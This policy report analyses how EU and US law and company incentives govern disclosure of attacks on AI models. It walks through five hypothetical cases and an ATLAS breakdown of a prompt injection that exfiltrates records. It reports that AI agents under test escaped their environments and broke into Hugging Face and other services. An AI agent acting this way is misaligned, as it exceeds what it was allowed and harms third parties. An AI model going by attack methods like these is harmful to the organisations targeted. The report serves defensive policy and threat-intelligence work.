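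If a foreign intelligence service stole the complete weights of a developer's best model, these laws might therefore not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Even then, the developer might not learn that the thief had used the model. The EU code's five-day deadline would apply to the same theft, so a developer could have to report it to the EU but not to California.

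The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition of a reportable incident. It included theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them, but only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state later replaced that definition with California's.

In California, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California exempts the reports from its public records law but will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

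In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was injured, so Arnold and Llerena considered whether the fourth category would cover the incident. They thought the agents might have used deception, but might also have just tried every available way to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. Increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to prove because the damage was limited. They concluded that these laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

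The fourth category is even less useful for reporting attacks by outsiders, because it is about a model deceiving its own developer. None of the four covers extraction or prompt injection unless the attack leads to injury or catastrophe.

### Cases A to E

The next table applies the rules to the five cases. It assumes that each company discovered the attack in November 2026, operates in the place named at the top of the column, has no publicly traded shares, and does not develop frontier models.

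| Case | What happened | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (evasion) | A bank loses 60,000 euros or dollars to one fraudster. Its services keep running and no customer data leaks. | Need not report | Must report the fraud, but not the attack on the model |
| B (data poisoning) | A lender finds the backdoor before anyone uses it. | Need not report | Need not report |
| C (model extraction) | A provider discovers that a competitor copied its credit model from ordinary answers. | Need not report | Need not report |
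| D (weight theft) | A software company loses the weights of a fraud model. The intruder takes nothing else and disrupts nothing. | May have to report, under NIS2 or the GDPR | Need not report |
| E (prompt injection) | An assistant leaks the names and national identity or Social Security numbers of 2,000 customers. | Must report to the data protection authority, and probably to the customers | Must notify the customers under state law |

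In case A, the US bank's duty to report comes from rules on financial crime. Banks must report a suspected crime to the Treasury's financial crimes unit if it involves at least $5,000 and they can identify a suspect, or at least $25,000 if they cannot. These reports are confidential. If the bank failed to connect the fraudster's payments, each might fall below the threshold, and the bank would report nothing.

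Only case E clearly requires a report in both places, and only because of the type of data that leaked. If the same hidden instruction had made the assistant send out the company's unreleased product plans instead, the data protection rules would not apply, and the company would probably not have to report the leak at all.

If the provider in case C or the company in case D were publicly traded in the US, it would have to disclose the copying if it was a material cybersecurity incident. This is easier to argue for stolen weights than for answers that a customer bought. In case B, the lender might have to report a large loss under DORA or the SEC's rule once people had used the trigger and defaulted on their loans, perhaps more than a year after the poisoning. When CIRCIA takes effect, it may also require the company in case D to report in the US, if the company is large enough and operates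 in a covered sector.

### The White House's demand for disclosure

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Later that week, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The task force responded in a statement that AI developers must report incidents immediately and repair any damage. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force called this a critical national security duty but specified no penalties for non-compliance in the statement.

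The task force does not appear to have the power to create such a duty. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's announcement did not say what authority the group would have. The safety accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary and seems to have no legal force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The task force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

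The government could still pressure a company that ignored the demand. One of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceptive practices. CNA says these might include concealing known security weaknesses. But such a case would be about misleading customers and would not establish a general duty to report attacks.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. The agencies created a category called a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. This definition excludes most of the attacks discussed here. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a planted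 backdoor as instructed, because an attacker directed them.

This distinction makes sense for people who study why agents misbehave, but it can be hard to apply to an unexplained event. In case E, the company might classify the leak as a control incident until somebody found the hidden instruction. The agencies also want companies to share information about near misses, which is unusual among the rules and proposals discussed here.

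The task force met on 12 November and discussed progress on national reporting standards for AI developers and ways to let critical infrastructure companies disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

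Accounts differ on whom that proposal would help. Shorouk News describes it as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. On Geller's account, it would mainly cover attacks made with AI, so a company might get no protection if someone poisoned or copied its own model.

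### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced models to provide incident reports, independent audits and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

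The FRONTIER Act had not become law by 1 December, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the bill, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting. The new version would override state AI laws only where they were less strict. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

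Anthropic has circulated a competing draft that would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

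These proposals might improve the record of incidents at a few large developers. They would do little for the bank, lender or small model provider in cases A to C. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, another House bill, would help people report and track AI flaws more generally. But Crowell & Moring describe that reporting as voluntary, and a list of flaws would not show how often attackers had exploited them.

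The gaps extend beyond the US and the EU. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Should harm or compromise trigger a report?

The main argument for requiring reports only after harm occurs is that it keeps their number manageable. If each of the 316,000 organisations in CISA's estimate had to report one successful evasion or prompt injection a month, CISA would receive about 3.8 million reports a year, or more than 10,000 a day. Most would describe minor incidents, such as a spam email that got past a filter or a chatbot tricked into writing something rude. Companies would spend time on paperwork, and the agency might overlook the few reports that mattered. Businesses have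 already complained about CIRCIA's scope and cost, even though it would cover only substantial incidents.

A reporting threshold based on harm can also be clearer for companies. A company usually knows if its service was down for a day or if an intruder took its customer files. It may not know whether a strange output resulted from an attack, and a law that punished it for guessing wrong would seem unfair.

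Some harm-based thresholds are vague, which weakens this argument. Companies can reasonably disagree about what counts as serious harm to property or materially increased catastrophic risk. Deciding whether an outsider copied the weights is fairly simple by comparison, once the company has investigated.

Arnold and Llerena object, more basically, that if developers must report only mass casualties or enormous damage, the government will learn little that it would not already have heard on the news. Reports are meant to help officials work out how dangerous an event was, so it makes little sense to require proof of the danger first. They argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they cause no harm.

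*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also recommends incident reporting, along with testing before release. It cites unauthorised access to Anthropic's model Mythos as an example of a major security incident.

Harm-based rules work especially badly when the harm falls on someone other than the organisation that was attacked. Suppose the company in case D sells its fraud model to 30 banks, and the thief practises on the stolen copy and then defrauds one of them. The company has suffered no obvious loss, and the bank sees only ordinary fraud. If the company had reported the theft, a regulator could have warned all 30 banks to watch for payments designed to fool that model. The warning would be much less useful by the time anyone could prove harm.

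A law could require organisations to report a few serious kinds of compromise, such as the theft of model weights, a confirmed backdoor in a model that makes decisions about people, or a prompt injection that made an agent send data outside the company, without requiring a report of every trick that works on a chatbot. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports for a broad range of incidents and detailed reports for a narrower group. Companies could report less urgent incidents periodically, and regulators could let them combine and anonymise the details.

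The lender in case B would then have to report the backdoor as soon as it found it, while other customers of the same supplier still had time to check their models. The rules would probably still not cover the fraud in case A, which seems acceptable for a single fraudster but less so for a method that works against many banks. A regulator could ask banks to report such a method once and give only totals after that.

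A duty triggered by compromise could also discourage companies from looking for compromises. Harm often becomes known without the company searching for it, for example when customers complain or a service stops. A backdoor or a copied model is usually found only if somebody searches for it, and a company that never searches has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report whatever an assessment reveals but no law sets how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to do a poor one. They recommend setting minimum requirements. Similar requirements for detecting attacks on models would have to include some monitoring and adequate logs.

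## Why organisations that know of an attack stay silent

Suppose the lender in case B finds the backdoor in its loan model before anyone exploits it. No law requires a report, so its managers must decide whether to make one voluntarily. A warning would let the supplier's other customers check their own models, but borrowers, shareholders and competitors would also learn that the lender had trained a model on sabotaged data. Reporting the backdoor would embarrass the lender and mostly benefit other companies.

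### Reputation

In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents said they had withheld a breach report because they feared backlash. The fear has some basis. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites earlier research on how markets react when companies announce breaches, and on managers who withhold or delay bad news.

According to an old argument in economics, this kind of silence can't last. If customers know that every company has checked its models, companies that found nothing will say so, and customers will suspect those that stay silent. Companies with minor problems will then disclose them to avoid suspicion, until only the companies with the worst problems stay silent.

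The argument fails when customers don't know whether a company has anything to report. Suppose customers believe that 5 in 100 companies have found an attack on their models, and all 100 say nothing. Customers will still think there is a 5% chance that any one of them has found an attack, but if a company discloses one, they will be certain. A company that announced it had found no attacks would reassure few people, because customers couldn't tell how hard it had looked. Poor detection across an industry therefore makes silence safer for the companies that do detect attacks.

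Concern for reputation probably keeps more evasion than model extraction out of the public record, because evasion is more embarrassing to admit. Anthropic and OpenAI appeared as the wronged owners of something valuable when they accused competitors of copying their models, but a bank that admitted a fraudster had fooled its model would look careless.

### Lawsuits, legal privilege and contracts

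A public account of an attack gives potential plaintiffs a date, a description and perhaps an admission of fault. In case E, any of the 2,000 customers whose records leaked could use it. But the law already requires the company to notify those customers, so fear of lawsuits better explains why it would send a vague notice than why it would send none. In case A, the bank took the money back from the shop, and few other people have a claim.

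Legal privilege also encourages companies to be vague about attacks. In US court cases, a company can usually withhold from its opponents its confidential communications with lawyers and documents prepared for a lawsuit. After a breach, a company may have its lawyers hire the investigators to help protect their report. Sharing the report with outsiders can weaken this protection, which is already uncertain. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an investigator's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

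However, privilege covers communications and documents, not the underlying facts. The company in case E could disclose that a hidden instruction in an email caused the leak and still withhold the investigators' report. Its lawyers might advise against disclosing even that, since a detailed explanation could help plaintiffs argue that the company should have prevented the attack. Other companies would then miss the analysis of what went wrong, which is the part they could learn most from.

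Contracts can keep a warning within a small group. If the company in case D sells its fraud model to 30 banks, its contracts may require it to tell the banks about the stolen weights and forbid the banks to tell anyone else. The contracts may also let the banks cancel or claim damages after a breach, which gives the company a reason to interpret "breach" narrowly. A confidentiality clause may still allow a public account that names no customers, but in a small market readers may guess who the customers are.

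### The fear of teaching attackers

A company may also stay silent because it doesn't want to show other attackers what works. With ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after the vendor has released a fix. Flaws in models are much harder to fix before publication. A developer can block one wording of a prompt injection, but attackers may find another. Retraining the model takes time and may not remove the weakness.

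In their policies, OpenAI says that model problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Google says that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" (quoted in Piao, Woods and Li, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). A company that waits for a complete fix before disclosing an attack may therefore never disclose it, but if it publishes the method sooner, criminals may be able to use it for years, possibly against other companies' models too.

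The usual reply is that users need a warning more when there is no fix, because their own precautions are then their only protection. Even before a better model is available, a company that hears about case E can stop its assistant from reading customer records, or require an employee to approve any email to an outside address.

Which side is right depends on how attackers and users respond. Suppose publication multiplies the number of attempts by *m*, and users' precautions stop a share *s* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Publication then multiplies the number of successful attacks by

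*m*(1 − *s*).

If precautions stop half of all attempts, successful attacks rise by 50% when attempts triple, but fall by 40% when attempts rise by only 20%.

A company can influence both numbers by what it publishes. The company in case E could recommend restricting outgoing mail and explain that an email made its assistant send out customer records. This would help defenders and tell attackers little that researchers haven't already published. The bank in case A has a harder choice, because other banks need to know which payments get low fraud scores, and fraudsters would want to know this too. It would do better to warn the other banks confidentially. The fear of teaching attackers is therefore a good reason to leave out details or limit the audience, but seldom to tell nobody.

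Telling only the vendor may not be enough. According to Piao and colleagues, researchers led by Boucher reported that a single invisible change to a text could mislead various commercial language models, but they got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

### Which flaws vendors want to hear about

Vendors also influence what outsiders report to them. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh examined the policies of 264 companies on the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws, and 40% ran bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The next table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

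| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small because most of the 48 policies did not mention most types. For instance, the 80% acceptance rate for adversarial examples comes from five mentions. When companies gave reasons for excluding a flaw, eight said it had too little demonstrable impact, seven considered it expected behaviour, five wanted problems they could reproduce, and two said they couldn't patch it.

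These rules make sense for a company that pays for each flaw, but they affect which flaws researchers look for. Someone who hopes to be paid will look for a prompt injection that leaks data every time rather than an altered image that fools a classifier one time in ten. Legal risk matters too. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised researchers some protection from legal action, compared with only 18% of those that didn't. And if an assistant runs on another company's model, a researcher may not know which company to tell.

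A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix flaws in its AI products. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had such a policy when it fixed a prompt injection flaw. The study covers policies up to August 2025, and some companies have probably updated theirs since. But even a perfect policy would mainly produce reports of flaws. A vendor that learned from its own records that criminals had exploited a flaw could still keep this to itself.

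### Why each company prefers silence

Suppose ten companies use similar models, and one of them discovers an attack. Disclosure would cost the victim 5, in whatever unit the companies use to measure profit, and help each of the other nine avoid losses worth 2. The group would gain

9 × 2 − 5 = 13.

The victim would still lose 5 by disclosing and nothing by staying silent, so it stays silent.

The result is the same if the companies take turns as victims. If each discovers one attack and discloses it, each loses 5 and gains 9 × 2 = 18 from the others' disclosures, for a net gain of 13. But a company that stayed silent while the others disclosed would gain 18. Whatever the others do, a company is better off by 5 if it stays silent. If all ten reason this way, each gains nothing instead of 13.

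The AI Incident Database similarly argues for a shared record by comparing AI with aviation, which became safe because the industry learned from its failures. It argues that without one, every product team starts from zero.

Several changes could make disclosure more attractive. Suppose the victim's cost of 5 consists of 2 in lost customers, 2 in lawsuits and 1 in staff time. The next table leaves out anything the victim would receive from other companies whether or not it disclosed the attack.

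| Change | Victim's result if it discloses | Victim's result if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 |
| Confidential reporting | −3 | 0 |
| Protection from lawsuits | −3 | 0 |
| Confidential reporting and protection from lawsuits | −1 | 0 |
| Reciprocity, with three other companies reporting | +1 | 0 |
| Legal duty, with an expected penalty of 6 | −5 | −6 |

Confidentiality and liability protection reduce the harm a victim suffers from disclosing an attack, but in this example the victim still loses by reporting unless it also gets something in return, such as help with the investigation. The non-profit MITRE already has a site where companies can confidentially report model tampering and other malicious acts, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields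 suggesting that confidential or non-punitive channels can strongly affect how many incidents people report.

Under a reciprocity rule, only companies that report attacks can see other members' reports. If a victim loses 5 by reporting and gains 2 from each other company that reports, it benefits from joining when three others report (a gain of 6) but not when only two do (a gain of 4). A sharing group may therefore never get started, even if it would work once enough companies took part. Confidentiality and liability protection would help by reducing the loss from reporting. If that loss were only 1, a single other participant would be enough.

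Reciprocity is also hard to enforce. A member that hides attacks on its systems can claim it found none, and the others can't tell whether this is true because many companies do find none. A group could avoid this problem by asking for things every member has, such as suspicious prompts or the results of tests with planted attacks.

A legal duty to disclose changes the choice by penalising silence. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a regulator discovers one in ten concealed attacks, the fine has to be more than 50 to outweigh a disclosure cost of 5. The chance of discovery might be far lower for an attack like case A, which leaves no visible damage outside the bank.

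Companies should be penalised for concealing an attack rather than for suffering one. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, who fears that companies will hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where the manufacturer may know about a defect that customers and regulators can't see. Parker wants incentives for companies to disclose such defects, and credible consequences if they don't act.

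Policymakers can combine these changes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has called for a national database where companies could report AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). But a database doesn't give companies a reason to report, and The Future Society acknowledged in a later report (2026) that effective incentives for disclosure are hard to create.

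### What companies tell investors

Chincholikar and Chawla measured how often known AI incidents appear in the reports that US-listed companies file with the SEC. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and could link 307 of them to 21 companies. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of those 307. For each linked incident, the researchers searched the annual, quarterly and current reports the company filed in the following 12 months.

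| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The seven disclosed incidents mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors led to a specific disclosure. The general language matched both the incident's technology and its harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

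The total of seven could be as low as five, depending on how one classifies the three legal-consequence cases, all of which a second reader put in other categories. The researchers probably didn't overlook many others, because they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that their search had missed.

The study doesn't measure how often companies keep incidents secret, because the database relies on media reports and the public could already have known about all 307 incidents. Most were not attacks on AI, and many may have been immaterial, since a chatbot's wrong answer is unlikely to affect the value of a company the size of Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla do not claim that any company broke the law. They also did not search blog posts or press releases, where a company might have discussed an incident.

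These limits make the result more informative about motives, because a company has less reputation to protect by omitting an incident that journalists have already covered. Yet these companies still rarely mentioned specific incidents to investors. This may be less because they wanted to hide the incidents than because companies have no duty to report immaterial events. Either way, someone looking for attacks on models would find few in securities filings. The bank in case A could lose money to evasion for years without a loss or lawsuit large enough to mention.

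### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They targeted servers and data, and did not fool, poison or copy a Hugging Face model. The incident shows how two companies disclosed the same event, but it is not evidence of how often attacks on models occur. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* gives most of the early dates.

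| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | The agents escape OpenAI's test environment. |
| 11 to 13 July | They break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, which it has already reported to law enforcement. |
| Weekend of 18 July | OpenAI finds evidence in its logs that its own tests were responsible. |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

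A company can give a useful warning before it has finished investigating an attack, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. It published the disclosure within days, although it didn't yet know who was behind the attack, which model the agents used or whether customer data was affected. The disclosure advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

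OpenAI commented publicly five days after Hugging Face did, The Record noted. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had also discovered the unusual activity, but did not say when. By the time OpenAI connected the breach to its tests, Hugging Face had published its account and the FBI had received a report, so OpenAI could hardly have expected its role to stay secret. Its disclosure therefore doesn't show what it would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed the breach.

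The first statements were also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that by 24 July executives at other companies were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the details of the hack released for others to study. Hugging Face then published a 23-page account, which Fortune contrasted with a seven-point update from OpenAI.

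That update, dated 28 July, revealed that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. They had used one to relay traffic and another to store data. A researcher who recorded the incident on 21 July would have missed all four. On 29 July, OpenAI added that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour and would publish their findings.

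OpenAI's disclosure helped at least one competitor. It prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Anthropic found six runs in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests had known the test machines were connected to the internet. OpenAI had no way to charge for this benefit, which is the kind that the nine other companies get in the invented example.

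Attacks on models will often lack the conditions that exposed this breach. Hugging Face saw stolen credentials and an intruder moving between its servers, which ordinary security monitoring can detect. Two companies also had records of the same events, so when one disclosed them, the other came under pressure to explain its part. In case A, only the bank has both the payments and the scores its model gave them, so if it doesn't disclose the attack, no other company is likely to.

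### How long disclosure takes

The security company Manifold has listed 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full explanation of the root cause, and the exact model and version were public in 12% (about seven).

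Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". The count starts when the agent first acts, so the companies may not have known about the incidents for all of that time.

The median also excludes undisclosed incidents. According to IT Brew, the list runs to 30 October, so it could include a September incident only if that incident became public within 60 days. Slower disclosures would be missing, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Manifold sells AI security and benefits if companies worry about their agents, so a check by independent researchers of how it chose and scored the incidents would be useful.

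Some of the delay may be reasonable. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that protecting customers may mean contacting a product's users before telling the public. That could justify a few weeks of public silence while users take precautions, but it would not justify leaving the cause out of the public account after that.

Leaving out the cause of an incident can also hide an attack on a model. If the company in case E announced the leak without its cause, the leak could go on a list like Manifold's as a case of an agent misbehaving, and readers would not learn that someone had attacked the assistant through an email.

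## What the missing reports mean for threat intelligence

When criminals attack a bank with new malware, the bank can send other banks a digital fingerprint of the file and the internet addresses it contacted. Within hours, the others can search their networks for both. Security teams call this kind of evidence threat intelligence. It describes who attacks, how, how often and with what result, in a form that defenders can act on. Little threat intelligence exists about attacks on AI models, because victims seldom recognise these attacks and seldom publish the ones they do recognise. The missing reports matter to the extent that one victim's report would have helped the next victim.

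### What would help a second victim

Much ordinary threat intelligence consists of technical indicators, which are traces that computers can search for automatically. The standards body OASIS maintains STIX, a common format for sharing information about cyber threats, which lets one bank's security software read another bank's list of malicious addresses and block them. The next table shows what the victims in the five cases could share.

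| Case | Possible indicators | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| A (evasion) | The payments, and the devices and delivery addresses behind them | Other banks, mainly for the devices and addresses |
| B (data poisoning) | The supplier's name, the file's fingerprint and the trigger | The supplier's other customers |
| C (model extraction) | Payment cards, internet addresses and sign-up details | Other companies that sell access to similar models |
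| D (weight theft) | The intruder's tools and addresses, and a fingerprint of the weights | Other possible targets, and websites where the thief might post the model |
| E (prompt injection) | The sender, the wording of the email and the address that received the records | Other companies whose assistants read mail |

A hostile input made for one company's model may be of little use to another company. The payment that got a score of 0.1 from the bank's model in case A might get 0.9 from another bank's model, which would have blocked it anyway. The exact payment is more useful to the second bank if both banks bought their model from the same vendor or trained their models on similar data.

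Patterns of accounts are more widely useful. Suppose the competitor in case C copies two providers' models and pays both with the same 50 cards. Each provider sees what look like 50 small lenders. If the providers compared their lists, they would find 50 shared customers who all signed up in the same month, which would be hard to explain innocently. They could compare scrambled card numbers to avoid sharing their customer lists, though they would still need legal advice on data protection and competition law.

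Descriptions of attack methods stay useful longer than indicators. The attacker in case E can reword the email in a minute, but the attack would be much harder without an assistant that reads outside mail, has access to customer records and can send messages without approval. A company that learned of this combination could remove one of the three capabilities, which would also protect it against wordings that nobody has tried yet.

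Identifying the attacker, known as attribution, helps most when it lets defenders predict what the attacker will do next. If the company in case D learned that a foreign intelligence service had taken its weights, other developers could expect a patient and well-funded intruder. The bank in case A would benefit less, since it wants to stop the payment whoever sent it. The reporting form by Bieringer and colleagues has no field for the attacker's identity, although they think ways of obtaining this information would greatly benefit research and the companies that use AI.

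Knowing how often each kind of attack happens helps defenders decide what to do first. Suppose a lender can afford only one of two measures: restricting its mail assistant or checking the data it buys. It expects a successful prompt injection to cost €400,000 and a backdoor €2 million. If the annual chance is 5% for the injection and 0.5% for the backdoor, the expected losses are €20,000 and €10,000, so it should start with the assistant. If the chances are 1% and 2%, the expected losses are €4,000 and €40,000, so it should start with the data. Published research could help the lender estimate whether each attack would work, but not how often anyone tries it.

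### Planning without a record

Companies that lack records of real attacks tend to prepare for the ones researchers publish, which can lead them to buy the wrong protection. A company might pay for an image classifier that resists changes too small for a person to see, while its attackers crop and blur their images. Similarly, an injection detector trained on well-known phrases can miss instructions written like an ordinary office memo. Without reports from victims, the developer may not find out that the product is failing.

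Risk scores are also less informative. The usual score for a software flaw, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and mainly measures how much damage the flaw could do. EchoLeak scored 9.3, although there is no public evidence that any criminal used it. For ordinary software, defenders can supplement CVSS with lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and with a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. That model is trained on records of past exploitation, and few exist for flaws in AI models. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that their form could later support severity scores like those of CVSS, but these would still not measure the likelihood of exploitation.

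An insurer needs to know how often losses occur and how much they cost. If a prompt injection costs €500,000 and the annual chance is between 0.1% and 5%, the expected annual loss per customer is between €500 and €25,000. The insurer can narrow this range using its own claims, without a public record or a count of attacks that never lead to a claim. If 200 customers go a year without a claim, the annual chance is unlikely to be above about 1.5%, which puts the expected loss below about €7,500.

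However, one quiet year is poor evidence about losses that would hit many customers at once. If each of the 200 customers has an independent 1% chance of a loss, the insurer expects to pay €1 million a year and will almost never pay more than €5 million. If they all use the same assistant, and there is a 1% chance that one attack hits them all, the expected payout is still €1 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing €100 million. To tell these situations apart, the insurer would need to know which models its customers use and whether an attack on one would work on the others.

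The public record also reflects who publishes. In 2026, the most detailed accounts of attacks on models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and many concerned distillation. Distillation may be the main threat to those three companies, which sell access to valuable models and employ investigators to look for copying, but readers could easily overestimate its importance for other organizations. A hospital that uses a model to read scans faces different threats, and nobody publishes comparable accounts for hospitals. Security vendors fill part of the gap with surveys and lists, but they concentrate on problems their products address.

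### Demonstrations as a substitute

Defenders can learn a lot from researchers without waiting for victims to report attacks. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, often with code that others can run, and it can lead to a fix before any criminal uses the flaw, as with EchoLeak. Researchers also have fewer reasons than victims to withhold details. A company can also hire a red team, people who attack its systems with permission, to test whether its monitoring would detect an attack. A red-team exercise is usually better evidence of whether an attack could happen to that company than a report about somebody else's system.

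This is a strong argument for testing, and ordinary software security relies on it too. But researchers tend to choose new and surprising attacks because those earn them credit, while criminals are happy to repeat dull ones. A researcher may also stop once the assistant has sent a dummy record to a test address. A criminal still has to find a company with valuable records, get the email past its filters and sell what comes back. Demonstrations seldom show at which of these steps most attackers fail, and that step might be the easiest place to stop them.

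Demonstrations and red teams are useful for deciding what a defence should withstand, but they cannot show how often real attacks occur, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on that defence.

### How analysts use ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS is the closest thing to a common language for attacks on AI. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS arranges attacks in a grid. Each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as gaining access or stealing data. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which have narrower sub-techniques. Each technique has a number and a description, and many link to countermeasures and case studies.

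An analyst would break case E down roughly like this:

1. Resource development: the attacker writes the instruction.
2. Execution: the assistant reads the email and follows the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, which has the number AML.T0051.001.
3. Exfiltration: the assistant uses its mail tool to send out the records (AML.T0086).
4. Impact: the customers' data is in a stranger's hands.

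For each step, the analyst can then check whether the company's logs would show it and whether any safeguard would stop it. In case E, a filter might stop step 2, but the company could also prevent step 3 by requiring an employee to approve outgoing mail. A red team can use the same list as a test plan. The numbers also help researchers compare reports. If one company calls an attack "email hijacking" and another calls it "a malicious prompt", a researcher may not realise that they mean the same kind of attack unless both reports include AML.T0051.001.

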